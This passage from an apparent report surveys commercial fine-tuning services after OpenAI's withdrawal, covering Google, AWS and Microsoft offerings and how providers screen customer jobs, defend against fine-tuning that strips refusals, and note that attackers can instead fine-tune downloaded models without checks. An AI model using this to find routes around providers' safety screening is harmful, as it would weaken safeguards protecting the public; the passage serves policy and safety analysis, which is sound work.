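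Neither the timeline nor the quoted parts of the e-mail mention safety. In a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer guesses that OpenAI wants the computing power for other purposes. The cost of screening jobs could have contributed, since a service with fewer customers has less revenue to pay for it, but there is no public evidence that it did. There is also no basis for treating the withdrawal as an admission that fine-tuning can't be made safe.

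Whatever the motive, OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning strictly limits access. New attackers can't open an account and start a job, and OpenAI has fewer customers to monitor. Attackers can still use other services, or download models and fine-tune them without any provider's checks.

The closing of OpenAI's fine-tuning service also makes outside research harder. Qi et al., Souly et al., Dubiński et al. and Egler et al. all used it to test commercial models. Researchers who want to repeat or extend that work will have to use another company's closed models, whose training methods and safeguards may differ.

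### Closed models that customers can still fine-tune

Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. On November 20, 2026, Google Cloud announced in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* that supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash was generally available. Google also offers a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores for its answers instead of on example answers. A provider can't directly apply the defense of adding refusals to the customer's examples to this method, because there may be no example answers. It would instead have to add harmful requests and reward the model for refusing them.

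Google has opened some models only to approved customers. In a June 2026 forum post, *Allowlist request*, a developer asks for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and says the model will conduct real-time interviews. A request like this lets the provider learn the stated use and choose relevant safety tests, but it doesn't prove that the customer is telling the truth.

Google Cloud's instructions for creating a tuning job include an optional evaluation after training. The customer chooses what to measure, and the example scores fluency. The instructions don't include a mandatory safety test, though Google may run one without describing it there.

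As of mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists four of Amazon's own language models (Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro and Nova Pro) and one from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Anthropic's much more capable recent models are not on the list. Nova 2 Lite is the only closed model in AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Both lists cover models and regions and don't describe safety checks.

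Microsoft continued to offer fine-tuning for several OpenAI models after OpenAI began closing its own service. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini. GPT-5 was available only in a private preview, and only for reinforcement fine-tuning. According to the page, when a customer pauses a job, Microsoft completes safety evaluations before making the partly trained model available, so pausing doesn't let the customer skip them.

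That list may no longer be accurate. In June, Microsoft scheduled the GPT-4.1 base models for retirement on October 14, 2026. It had told customers that they must start fine-tuning GPT-4o by March 31, 2026 to keep access, and that training would continue until at least the end of September. Customers can run fine-tuned GPT-4o models they have already deployed on Microsoft's service until March 31, 2027, about 11 weeks longer than on OpenAI's.
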